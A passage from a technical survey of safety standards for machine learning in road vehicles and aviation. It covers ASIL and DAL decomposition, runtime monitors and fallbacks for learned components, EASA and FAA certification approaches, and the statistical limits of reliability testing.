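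The monitor has to meet this goal alone. Its developers must assume that the planner could output any path at any moment, including one straight into a stationary lorry, and they cannot count the millions of kilometres it has driven without doing so as evidence. At 36 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 126 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore detect the lorry at that distance, determine that the planned path leads into it, and apply the brakes. On a wet road with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the distance is 180 metres, so the monitor must either estimate how slippery the road is or always assume the worst case. The whole chain from sensor to brakes has to meet ASIL D.

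It also needs a fallback for when it rejects a path. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* notes that the standard was designed mainly for functions that can switch off when they detect a fault. Power steering, for example, can switch off and leave the driver to turn a heavier wheel. An automated car has to keep steering while it slows down, so a fallback that can do this has to meet the original ASIL too.

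The motorway example adds a second safety goal, also at ASIL D, of avoiding hard braking without cause. The monitor is no longer a second line of defence for this goal, because a false alarm violates it whatever the planner does. The monitor must therefore also avoid false alarms to ASIL D. The planner can also brake without cause, and to prevent this the monitor would have to establish when the road ahead is clear and block hard braking then. A simpler solution is to limit how hard the planner may brake and let only the monitor command harder braking. This makes the planner's mistakes less severe but does not prevent the monitor's false alarms.

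The monitor needs very capable perception to meet both goals. A radar receives echoes from bridges, signs and crash barriers as well as from stationary lorries. If the monitor brakes for all of them, it causes the motorway hazard, but if it ignores stationary echoes, it misses the lorry. Distinguishing the lorry from the other objects at 126 metres is the kind of task that leads developers to use neural networks.

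A learned monitor would then need ASIL D itself. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) points out that ISO 26262 implicitly assumes developers have a full specification, which the monitor's developers would again lack. Splitting the monitor into a learned part at QM(D) and a conventional part at D(D) only repeats the problem one level down.

The method works much better at low speed. A shuttle moving at 5 metres per second needs about 4.6 metres to stop under the same assumptions. A laser scanner can detect almost any solid object at that range without classifying it, and an unnecessary stop is unlikely to hurt anyone outside the vehicle. A narrow operational design domain therefore helps this split more than a better planner would, because the planner gets no credit.

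### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning systems and explicitly excludes the systems' nominal performance. Suppose the monitor's radar mistakes a metal sign bridge for a lorry and the car brakes, causing an accident. No part has failed and the software meets its specification, so the accident falls outside the standard unless someone identifies a fault.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It deals with functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in what a system is specified to do or in how well it can do it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes it as an argument framework that calls for measures in design, verification, validation and operation. The standard applies where safety depends on using sensors and complex algorithms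 to interpret the vehicle's surroundings.

Under this method, engineers first look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. Examples are low sun behind a pedestrian and a radar echo from a bridge on a rising road. Engineers then sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce known hazards by improving a sensor, adding another one or restricting where the system may operate. To find unknown hazards, they test widely and monitor vehicles in service. Before release, they must argue that the remaining risk from known and unknown hazards is acceptable.

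An ASIL does not measure the risk from functional insufficiencies, because it grades only protection against faults. In Fowler's subtraction, the risk reduction that a failure-free function provides falls under ISO 21448, and most of the rest falls under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 has no counterpart to ISO 26262's decomposition table. A developer who adds a monitor to address an insufficiency has to show how much the monitor helps in the relevant scenarios.

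For a learned component, the boundary between the two standards is unclear. A network's recurring mistakes are systematic failures by definition, but they also look like insufficiencies because the network runs exactly as its developers built it. In practice, engineers mostly treat them as insufficiencies, which leaves much of the risk from a learned component outside the ASIL system.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and requirements on an AI system

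ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. According to its introduction, it tailors or extends ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of AI systems, and ISO 21448 to address their insufficiencies. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine-tuning network whose task doesn't require interpreting the road.

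PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. Engineers first analyse the vehicle under the older standards, set safety goals and derive requirements for the "encompassing system", the larger system that contains the AI. They then allocate some of these requirements to the AI system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies this division to a model that estimates a battery's state of charge. The AI system and its models fall under PAS 8800, while ISO 26262 still applies to the parts around them.

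The AI developers turn the allocated requirements into more detailed ones. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), they also draw on functional requirements, the definition of the input space, desirable safety properties, safety analyses, and insufficiencies discovered in operation. Each detailed requirement must trace back to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a possible cause of an insufficiency. If the AI system meets a requirement only for part of its input space, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the encompassing system, which can then add a monitor or restrict the operating conditions. This feedback is probably the most useful part of the process for a layered design, because the designers of the outer layers learn from it what those layers have to catch.

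The specification has a clause and an annex on architectural and development measures. The headings in ISO's final draft include architectural redundancy, handling data unlike the training data, calibrating confidence and estimating uncertainty, monitoring several scores at once, and monitoring a changing environment. ISO adapted the redundancy patterns from TR 5469. Developers must choose sufficient measures and argue that they are effective.

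Under PAS 8800, a learned component's ASIL still comes from the vehicle-level analysis along with the allocated requirement, and the rules for splitting it remain those of ISO 26262. ISO does not list a new integrity scale or decomposition scheme among the document's additions. ISO says in the introduction that AI is used too widely and changes too quickly for it to give detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk. A network can therefore receive a requirement at ASIL D, but its developers have to argue for each project that their training methods and error rate are sufficient, because PAS 8800 does not specify what ISO would consider enough for D. AI may also serve as a safety mechanism, so PAS 8800 does not rule out a learned monitor.

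*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the specification for assuming that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper says no one has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask the human to take over.

A new project led jointly by Chinese and American experts aims to divide a failure limit for automated driving among AI subsystems in different scenarios. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reports that Li Bo of China's automotive standards institute cites a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours. Dividing a rate this way is sound for subsystems that must all work. If each of ten has a limit of one failure per 100,000 hours, the total cannot exceed one per 10,000, even if the failures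 are related. The overall limit is 10,000 times the hardware target for ASIL D, so for a hazard at that level, other layers would have to catch nearly all of these failures.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 only partly solve the further problems that language models raise in vehicles. It notes that PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model pursues what people intend.

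### The stop-sign example

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, gives the most detailed public example of PAS 8800 in use. The example is a network that detects stop signs. The network draws boxes around signs in camera images and labels them. Other software combines the results with other information to decide whether to stop.

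Hawkins starts with an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles of driving and divides it by the number of signs the car is expected to meet in that distance. This gives an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins then derives a requirement for single images from this probability and the car's braking performance. The network must detect a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres. It must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because the car could otherwise brake on the main road for a sign that applies to an exit lane.

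A detector's per-frame detection rate is not enough to calculate how often a car will miss a stop sign, because misses may not be independent across frames. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, which gives 60 frames at ten frames a second. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the chance of missing the sign in all 60 would be about 10⁻⁷⁸. But a detector that detects 19 signs out of 20 in every frame, and the twentieth in none, also has a 95% detection rate, and a car using it would drive past one stop sign in 20.

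Real detectors are somewhere in between, because successive frames of a sign share the same light and obstructions. The 95% figure does not measure how strongly the misses are correlated as a result. It also gives a frame taken at 60 metres the same weight as one taken while the car waits at the line, although only the frame at 60 metres can help the car stop in time.

Testers should therefore count signs rather than frames, treating sixty frames of one sign as one trial. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of a late or missed detection is at most 1% per sign, they would need to test about 300 different, representative signs with no such failures. For a probability of one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000. The errors of two different networks on the same sign also can't be assumed to be independent, and researchers have measured how often they coincide.

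False detections are correlated too. Hawkins's requirement on them seems to allow a false stop sign in one of every 100 frames, or about one every ten seconds. The car can filter these out by waiting for several detections in a row, but this will not filter out a stop sign in an advertisement that stays in view for five seconds.

The network's developers then replace the three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score, from 0 to 1, combines missed signs, false detections and how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones. Hawkins recognises that someone has to justify this step, which is difficult. Suppose the car estimates distance from a sign's apparent size, and a sign 75 centimetres wide at 80 metres takes up about nine pixels. A box that is one pixel too wide and too high still overlaps the true one by more than 80%, but it puts the sign about 8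 metres too close. Hawkins asks for calculations showing that a box with too little overlap also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The safety argument depends on the converse, that a box with enough overlap always meets the limit.

The rest of the example shows what the evidence might look like. The developers start with about 52,000 images from German roads, remove signs that do not occur in the UK, and add synthetic rain, fog and glare. People who did not work on the network prepare the verification data. The chosen model scores above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale, and Hawkins suggests that the team might have to limit how much fog the system can operate in.

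The example does not name an ASIL. The platform has several parallel channels, and a filter that rejects bad images before they reach the network can trigger a safe state. These parts outside the network would have to supply most of the integrity, because a detector that may miss 5% of frames cannot do so by itself.

### Other rules and revisions under way

ISO/TS 5083:2025 covers the safety of automated driving systems as a whole. Its Annex B applies PAS 8800 to them, which connects the requirements on a learned component to the design of the complete driving system. UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It does not prescribe how to split integrity requirements between components, so a developer may use ASIL decomposition or another method that the argument can support. The draft UN regulation on automated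 driving systems, which regulators scheduled for a vote in June 2026, also relies on a safety case, along with manufacturer audits, tests and in-service monitoring. Both UL 4600 and the draft regulation require the manufacturer to show that the learned component and its monitor are safe together, and neither lowers the burden of proof for the component because a monitor is present.

ISO is revising ISO 26262. In January 2024, UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would not appear before 2027 and would include updates for AI. A twelve-week ballot on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), which covers supporting processes, began on 14 October 2026, as did the ballot on the guidelines in *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026). The scope of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2026)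 still includes decomposition and excludes nominal performance. Comments on a working draft of that part closed on 3 March 2026. Until ISO publishes the new edition, the 2018 decomposition table applies.

PAS 8800 is also due to become a full standard in several parts. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements. Part 2 will apply to any AI technology and leave machine learning to later parts, so any detailed requirements for a learned planner or monitor will not come soon.

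## What aviation standards prescribe

Aviation has a rule for splitting levels that resembles ASIL decomposition, but it does not let a developer assign the full level to one part of a function and no level to the other. If the function's failure could destroy an aircraft, a developer who holds one part to the highest level may lower the rest, but no further than DAL C. A learned component in such a function therefore needs its own level.

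### Severity, probability and assurance level

Engineers list the ways each function of an aircraft can fail, including loss of the function and wrong output, and rate the effect of each failure. American and European guidance for large aeroplanes links each rating to a probability limit and a DAL.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
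| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants, or a crew too overloaded to fly accurately | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much higher workload | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller margins or higher workload | 10⁻³, for reference only | D |
| No safety effect | None | None | E |

The limit for catastrophic failures comes from the accident record. Regulators started from about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth to aircraft systems, which gives 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each 10⁻⁹. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 9 × 10⁷ hours, so a condition at this limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that fleet. Large aeroplanes must also be designed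 so that no single failure is catastrophic, however improbable.

The probability limit covers random hardware failures, and the DAL covers design errors. Unlike IEC 61508, the aviation software standard DO-178C does not credit a development process with a number, so developing software to DAL A does not justify entering 10⁻⁹ for it in a calculation. This is awkward for learned components, because testers can measure their error rates but a DAL does not use them. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, found neither a broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for machine learning nor an agreed way to demonstrate its assurance.

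The severity rating also depends on how the crew is expected to respond to a failure, and assumptions about that response were wrong in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

### Functions, items and the permitted splits

Suppose an airliner has a camera-based system that guides it to touchdown. A neural network finds the runway's outline in the images, and conventional software turns the outline into steering commands. Wrong guidance close to the ground could crash the aeroplane, so the guidance function has a *function* development assurance level (FDAL) of A. Each piece of software or complex hardware that implements the function gets an *item* development assurance level (IDAL). If nothing else protects the aeroplane, the network's IDAL is also A.

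ARP4754A, the 2010 guidelines from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE for developing aircraft and their systems, lets developers lower some of these levels in two ways. Both remain in the 2023 revision, ARP4754B. They apply to a "functional failure set", a group of independent members (functions or items) whose errors can cause the failure condition only in combination.

| Failure condition | A single member | Option 1 | Option 2 |
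|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One member at A, the others no lower than C | Two members at B, the others no lower than C |
| Hazardous | B | One member at B, the others no lower than D | Two members at C, the others no lower than D |

The landing system could pair a network at C with one conventional monitor at A, or with two independent monitors at B if either monitor alone can stop wrong guidance from reaching the controls. A single monitor at B is also permitted if the network is at B rather than C.

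Level C is only the minimum, because a member whose own errors can cause a failure worse than major needs the level assigned to that failure's severity. For example, if the monitor takes two seconds to reject bad guidance, and in that time the aeroplane can hit the runway hard enough to seriously injure a few people, the network alone can cause a hazardous failure and needs Level B.

Members must have independent requirements and independent development, so that no single mistaken requirement or design error affects both. If two functions at FDAL B have different requirements but run on the same operating system, an error in the operating system could defeat both, so the operating system's IDAL is A. Fenn and colleagues point out that developers can take credit for a split only once. If the aircraft's designers have already lowered the landing system's level because the crew has another way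 to land, the system's own designers cannot use a monitor to lower the network's level again.

DO-178C sets nearly as many objectives for software at DAL C (62) as at DAL A (71), and far more than at DAL D (26). At C, but not at D, developers must trace the code to detailed requirements and show that their tests have run every statement. A network's untraceable weights therefore become a serious obstacle at C, which is the lowest level a learned component can have in a catastrophic failure set. In a hazardous failure set, it could stay at D.

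### What a monitor or a backup leaves unprotected

Fenn and colleagues start with a single channel, in which the network inherits every safety requirement of the function. They consider this acceptable only where those requirements are minimal.

Their "active-monitor" pattern adds a monitor that can disconnect the complex function or mark its output as invalid. ARP4754A typically allows level A for the monitor and level C for the complex function. This is attractive if the monitor is simple. In the landing system, the monitor could compare the network's image-based position estimate with satellite navigation and a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground.

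Suppose the network gives dangerously wrong guidance on one landing in 1,000 and flights last two hours on average. Wrong guidance then occurs 5 × 10⁻⁴ times per flight hour, and the monitor must miss fewer than one case in 500,000 to keep the rate of undetected wrong guidance below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The monitor's DAL does not establish whether it can detect that share of the network's errors from a satellite position and a height.

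The pattern also does not protect against loss of the function. Every time the monitor rejects the network's output, the crew loses guidance close to the ground. If the analysts rate that loss as major, it may happen at most 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour, or once in 50,000 landings. Even a perfect monitor would disconnect this network on one landing in 1,000, which is fifty times the allowed rate. Either the network must improve or another source of guidance must take over when it is disconnected.

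In the "backup" pattern, a second function, such as guidance from the radio beams of an instrument landing system, takes over when the main one stops. With conventional software, the main function can be at level A and the backup at level C. Fenn and colleagues suggest the reverse for a learned function, with the network at level C and the backup at level A.

This pattern has no monitor, so the network must detect that its own output is missing or wrong, suspend itself and alert the backup. Missing output is fairly easy to detect, but a network that mistakes a taxiway for the runway may produce a steady, confident and wrong position, and then the backup never starts. Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that learned perception systems can diagnose such errors, even with conventional processing before and after the network.

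A backup that guides the aeroplane as well as the network does may make the network unnecessary. A more limited "limp home" backup is easier to build, but the aeroplane may depend on it often. At an airport without radio beams, the backup might be an automatic climb away from the runway. This is safe once, but not if several attempts leave the aeroplane short of fuel.

Manufacturers commonly combine the two patterns, using a monitor that switches to the backup. The monitor and backup need the full level, while conventional software in the main channel could be at DAL C. Fenn and colleagues doubt that the levels can be assigned so easily when the main channel is learned. A monitor that receives only the network's inputs must identify where in the operating domain the network performs badly. If the monitor receives only the outputs, someone must define a safe output without reference to the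 camera image. A monitor with its own sensors could detect conditions in which the network is known to perform badly, such as fog, but only if the monitor's developers understand those conditions with the rigour of DAL A. That knowledge comes from developing the network, which is done to a lower level.

Another objection to separate sensors comes from Jha, Rushby and Shankar, whose work Fenn and colleagues cite. They expect the main channel's perception to be better resourced than a monitor's, and would have the monitor build its own model of the surroundings from the same inputs. This improves the monitor's perception, but a dirty lens could then affect both the main channel and the monitor.

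### ASTM F3269 and runtime assurance

ASTM International's standard practice F3269, whose current version dates from 2021, covers the combined arrangement. It describes how to use runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions, and is meant for functions that developers cannot get approved to the necessary level by conventional means.

One or more monitors, a switch and one or more fallbacks form a "wrapper" around the complex function. The wrapper also needs reliable inputs, so a separate part may check the sensor data before the monitors use them. Under certain assumptions, engineers can use control theory to prove that the fallback takes over in time.

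Everything in the wrapper must meet the full level required of the function, including any input checks on which the monitors rely. Developers sometimes violate this requirement in vision systems by feeding the monitor images that have already passed through the system's conventional code for range checking and scaling. The monitor then depends on code developed to the network's lower level. Developers must either raise that code to the monitor's level or give the monitor the raw inputs.

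For a wrapper at DAL A, Fenn and colleagues derive three conditions from current development practice:

- The learned function must reach at least DAL C, and only if nobody has already taken credit for the split at a higher level of the design.
- The monitors must correctly detect all of the learned function's failure conditions under all operating conditions.
- No failure of the learned function may cause a monitor to fail.

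Fenn and colleagues think developers could meet the last condition by isolating the two parts, but are unsure whether anyone can meet the others. Many monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data are themselves learned, and would need DAL A. Inputs that resemble the training data but that the network handles badly are even harder to detect, because nobody knew about the weakness when they specified the monitor.

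They also cite compelling evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation, from a system that prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its designers could define the danger by the aircraft's path and the terrain, regardless of the pilot's intentions. The landing system is harder to monitor because the aeroplane is supposed to approach the ground, so the monitor has to determine whether it is approaching the right place.

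### Other ways of containing a network

Fenn and colleagues looked at several newer designs, most of them from road vehicles, and found them less helpful in aircraft.

In one design, conventional software replaces a network's estimate with a worst-case value when the network's reported uncertainty is too high. An adaptive version accepts more uncertainty in low-risk situations, so a car does not always have to drive as if the road were icy. Fenn and colleagues object that aircraft designers must keep margins for unforeseen conditions, and that such a design trades those margins for performance. The design also relies on the network's reported uncertainty being high when its estimate is wrong.

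Another design enlarges the boxes that a network draws around obstacles so that each box is certain to contain the whole obstacle. The enlargement needed depends on how well the boxes overlapped the true outlines in training. If the overlap, measured as shared area divided by combined area, could be as low as one half, each box would have to be three times as wide and three times as high. The method gives no protection when the network fails to detect an obstacle, which is the most dangerous error, because there is no box to enlarge.

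A design for a drone collision-avoidance system divides the inputs between several networks and a conventional lookup table, which handles the inputs on which the networks are known to perform poorly. Only one part is responsible for any given input, and nothing else catches its mistakes. The table is therefore not a backup for the networks, and every part keeps the full integrity level. The design uses less memory and power than using the table for everything, but it does not reduce the evidence required for the networks.

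### EASA's ceiling on learned items

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed guidance on machine learning in aircraft. Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, dates from March 2024 and is not binding. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* reports that EASA has been applying the concept paper's objectives to individual certification projects. That paper, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, compares European and American policy.

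EASA sorts applications into AI Levels by how much authority the system has:

- At Level 1, the AI assists people, who make the decisions and carry out all the actions.
- At Level 2, it can also select and carry out actions automatically, while a person keeps full oversight and can override it.
- At Level 3, it has full authority, with either remote supervision or none.

These levels don't measure how much harm an error could do. A display that only shows pilots where the runway is would be at Level 1, but if they follow it in fog, an error could kill everyone on board. EASA therefore scales its objectives by both the level and the DAL.

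In Issue 02, EASA also limits the IDAL of items in the part of the system that contains the model. For supervised learning, where developers train a model on labelled examples, it will initially accept no items at IDAL A or B. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only IDAL D. EASA explains that there is little operating experience and that nobody yet has an accepted way to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

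Supervised learning is capped at level C, which is also the lowest level ARP4754A allows for a member of a catastrophic failure set. A learned item can therefore contribute to a catastrophic failure condition only at level C, and only if the design also includes one other member at level A or two others at level B.

Whether EASA would accept even that depends on how it reads another sentence in Issue 02, which rules out any level reduction "for items within AI/ML constituents". A constituent is the model together with the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Read narrowly, the sentence stops developers from lowering the model's level because of a filter inside the same constituent, but still lets them lower it because of a monitor outside. Bezzecchi and colleagues read it more broadly, as giving an ML element no relief for being part of a larger system.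 On that reading, the landing network would need level A, like the function it serves, and EASA would reject it. The wording favours the narrow reading, but a developer would be wise to get EASA's agreement before designing the monitor.

EASA asks for "learning assurance" in place of tracing code to requirements. Developers must show that their data represent the conditions of use, that the trained model meets its performance targets on independent data, and that converting it to run on the aircraft's computer has not made it worse. They must also give numerical limits on how much worse the model could perform on new data than in testing. This objective is among the hardest, and EASA has funded research into ways of meeting it.

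EASA accepts that developers may not be able to meet all these objectives, because they cannot fully explain what a network does. It uses "safety risk mitigation" to cover the remaining risk, and a monitor with a conventional backup is an obvious way to provide this mitigation. However, mitigation supplements learning assurance, so the developer still has to produce the evidence for the model's own level.

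### The proposed European rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for binding rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the rulemaking task has four parts: a general framework, guidance on complying with it, changes to the rules for the areas of aviation named in the AI Act, and changes for other areas such as aerodromes.

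The NPA covers AI that assists people or works with them (Levels 1 and 2). EASA told the training publisher Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not allow a certified system to keep learning in operation. Developers can instead retrain a model offline and release it as a controlled update.

The consultation has not yet led to a decision. Comments closed in March 2026, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not responded to them by 10 September. EASA had planned a second NPA for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, but had not issued it by September. Until EASA adopts these rules, manufacturers must agree on conditions with the agency for each project.

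EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit knowledge) and Level 3.

The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes two ideas in the proposed issue that are directly relevant to splitting integrity. The first would let a system with a proven "net safety benefit" have its required assurance level lowered by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a set minimum. This differs from every split described so far because the credit comes from accidents the system prevents, not from another part that catches its errors. This reduction is reasonable for a warning system that pilots could do without, but less so once they rely on it. The second is that,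 for Level 3, an independent "operational oversight system" could take over the human's job of watching the system. It would in effect be a monitor, and EASA would have to decide what level it needs.

### What ARP6983 and ED-324 require

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for developing machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026 and was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot (SAE International & EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

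The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, up to DAL C. The committee has not agreed on DAL A or B. For air traffic control, the August 2025 draft allows software one level more critical than EASA accepts in Issue 02, so a developer could follow the new standard and still exceed EASA's limit.

Developers start from the usual system safety assessment, which sets the level. They write requirements for the ML constituent, including how accurate it must be and what data they need. They then collect and check the data, train the model, verify it against the requirements, and implement it as ordinary software or hardware under the existing standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers can't check whether the installed model still behaves like the trained one until the parts are together in the wider system.

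The committee treats a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds. These positions are consistent only if a model that is wrong on 1% of images can count as correct because its requirement permits 1%. The system's designers must then assume these errors will occur and handle them outside the model. This is sensible, and it means that a network at DAL C has a known error rate that a conventional item at DAL C would not be expected to have.

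### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has preferred to start with real applications and write general rules later. When a project raises a question that existing rules do not cover, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an "issue paper". In its 2024 roadmap on AI, the FAA favours starting with non-critical functions and with models that no longer learn.

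Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins Aerospace, describe a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins deliberately chose a function at DAL D, and the pilots decide whether to follow its advice. Collins described to the FAA the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results, and the two agreed on a method of compliance that covers several kinds of equipment. The network did not get a lower level for being only one part of the software.

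This shows that the FAA can approve a way to certify a network under existing rules. It is less informative about a layered design for a critical function, because a network at level D does not need traceable code and could not be used in a catastrophic failure set.

The FAA has a reservation about the joint standard as well: it concentrates on how people develop a model, while the FAA wants more evidence about the finished one. In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed what it expects applicants to specify and demonstrate:

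- how closely the model's output matches the reference data
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating conditions
- its expected error in use, and the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much small changes in the input affect the output
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

Direct evidence of this kind is more useful to the designer of a monitor, who needs to know how often and in what circumstances the network will be wrong. The flight hours needed to collect it also help explain why a ceiling at C is about right for now. Demonstrating a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 representative hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate in one year. Demonstrating a rate below 10⁻⁷ would take the same fleet about 100 years.

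Learned items may be easier to introduce on small aeroplanes. For the lightest class, with a single piston engine, the FAA's guidance has accepted a limit of 10⁻⁶ and DAL C even for catastrophic failures. Capping learned items at DAL C would therefore not by itself exclude them from any function on such an aircraft. The FAA roadmap also proposes gaining early experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

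### Objections from pilots and industry

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the "sole decision-making authority". It cautioned against rules that could give AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It wants AI held to the same standards as any other system and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses. It also worries that a system operating outside its design conditions may produce a made-up answer without alerting the crew.

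EASA addresses the last point by requiring developers to define the operating conditions, monitor performance in service and give users explanations they can act on. It does not meet the pilots' demands on authority, because a Level 2 system may act on its own while a person supervises it. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, concedes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and asks for workable arrangements for training, alerts, override and recovery.

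The pilots' argument about supervision is stronger than their argument for equal standards. A pilot who is expected to override a learned system is its monitor and sometimes its fallback, and no one can assign a DAL to a pilot. If the landing network leads the aeroplane towards a taxiway in fog, the pilot has less information than the network and a few seconds to decide. The demand for equal standards is harder to defend because a network cannot meet DO-178C at DAL C as written. The demand therefore amounts to a ban, unless the pilots mean an equal level of safety. EASA says AI must not lower safety expectations, and it offers learning assurance as a different way to meet them. Nobody has yet shown that the two routes give equal safety at the same DAL.

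Manufacturers are more concerned about having to certify everything twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate European and American processes could make machine learning too expensive to use, including in equipment that would prevent accidents. They ask the regulators to adopt the joint standard quickly, recognise each other's approvals under the existing US-EU safety agreement, and run pilot projects together.

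The regulators have pledged to cooperate on new technologies, and the FAA was in the group that helped EASA draft the NPA, along with Boeing, Thales, CAE and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. They still want different things from the joint standard. EASA needs it soon, to support rules that the AI Act requires it to write, and insists that it cover air traffic management as well as aircraft. The FAA would prefer more on the finished model. A manufacturer that wants to sell a learned component in both Europe and the United States should therefore plan to produce both kinds of evidence and keep the component at DAL C or below.

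## What probability theory says about splitting integrity

Testing can show that a component fails rarely, but not that it fails as rarely as the highest integrity levels require. Splitting a requirement between two parts might get around this limit, because the product of two modest failure probabilities can be very small. Whether multiplying them is valid depends on what the two probabilities describe.

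### How far testing can go

The earlier figures for SIL 4 follow a general rule. To show with 95% confidence that a constant failure rate is below r per hour, testing must accumulate about 3/r hours without a failure. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, that means three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7/r hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Fixing faults as they turn up does not shorten this enough. In one program the paper analyses, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to under 0.0008 as programmers removed the first six faults. If that trend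 continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of future reliability than people tend to assume. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that after t hours without a failure, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of surviving another s hours at t/(t + s). For this observer, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more, and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting a million more.

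They applied similar reasoning to development methods. If a method has produced a good enough system n times out of n, the expected chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this leaves an 8% chance that the next system will fall short. That is weak support for IEC 61508's convention of claiming that software meets a numerical target because of how it was developed. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still did not agree on what following its practices for a given SIL entitles them to claim. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, but acknowledges in Part 7 that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

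Since 1993, faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. The 2011 article notes that doubts then shift to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each answer was right. For a neural network, the oracle is often a set of human labels. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, testers cannot use those labels to demonstrate an error rate of one in 100,000.

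### Why two channels do not simply multiply

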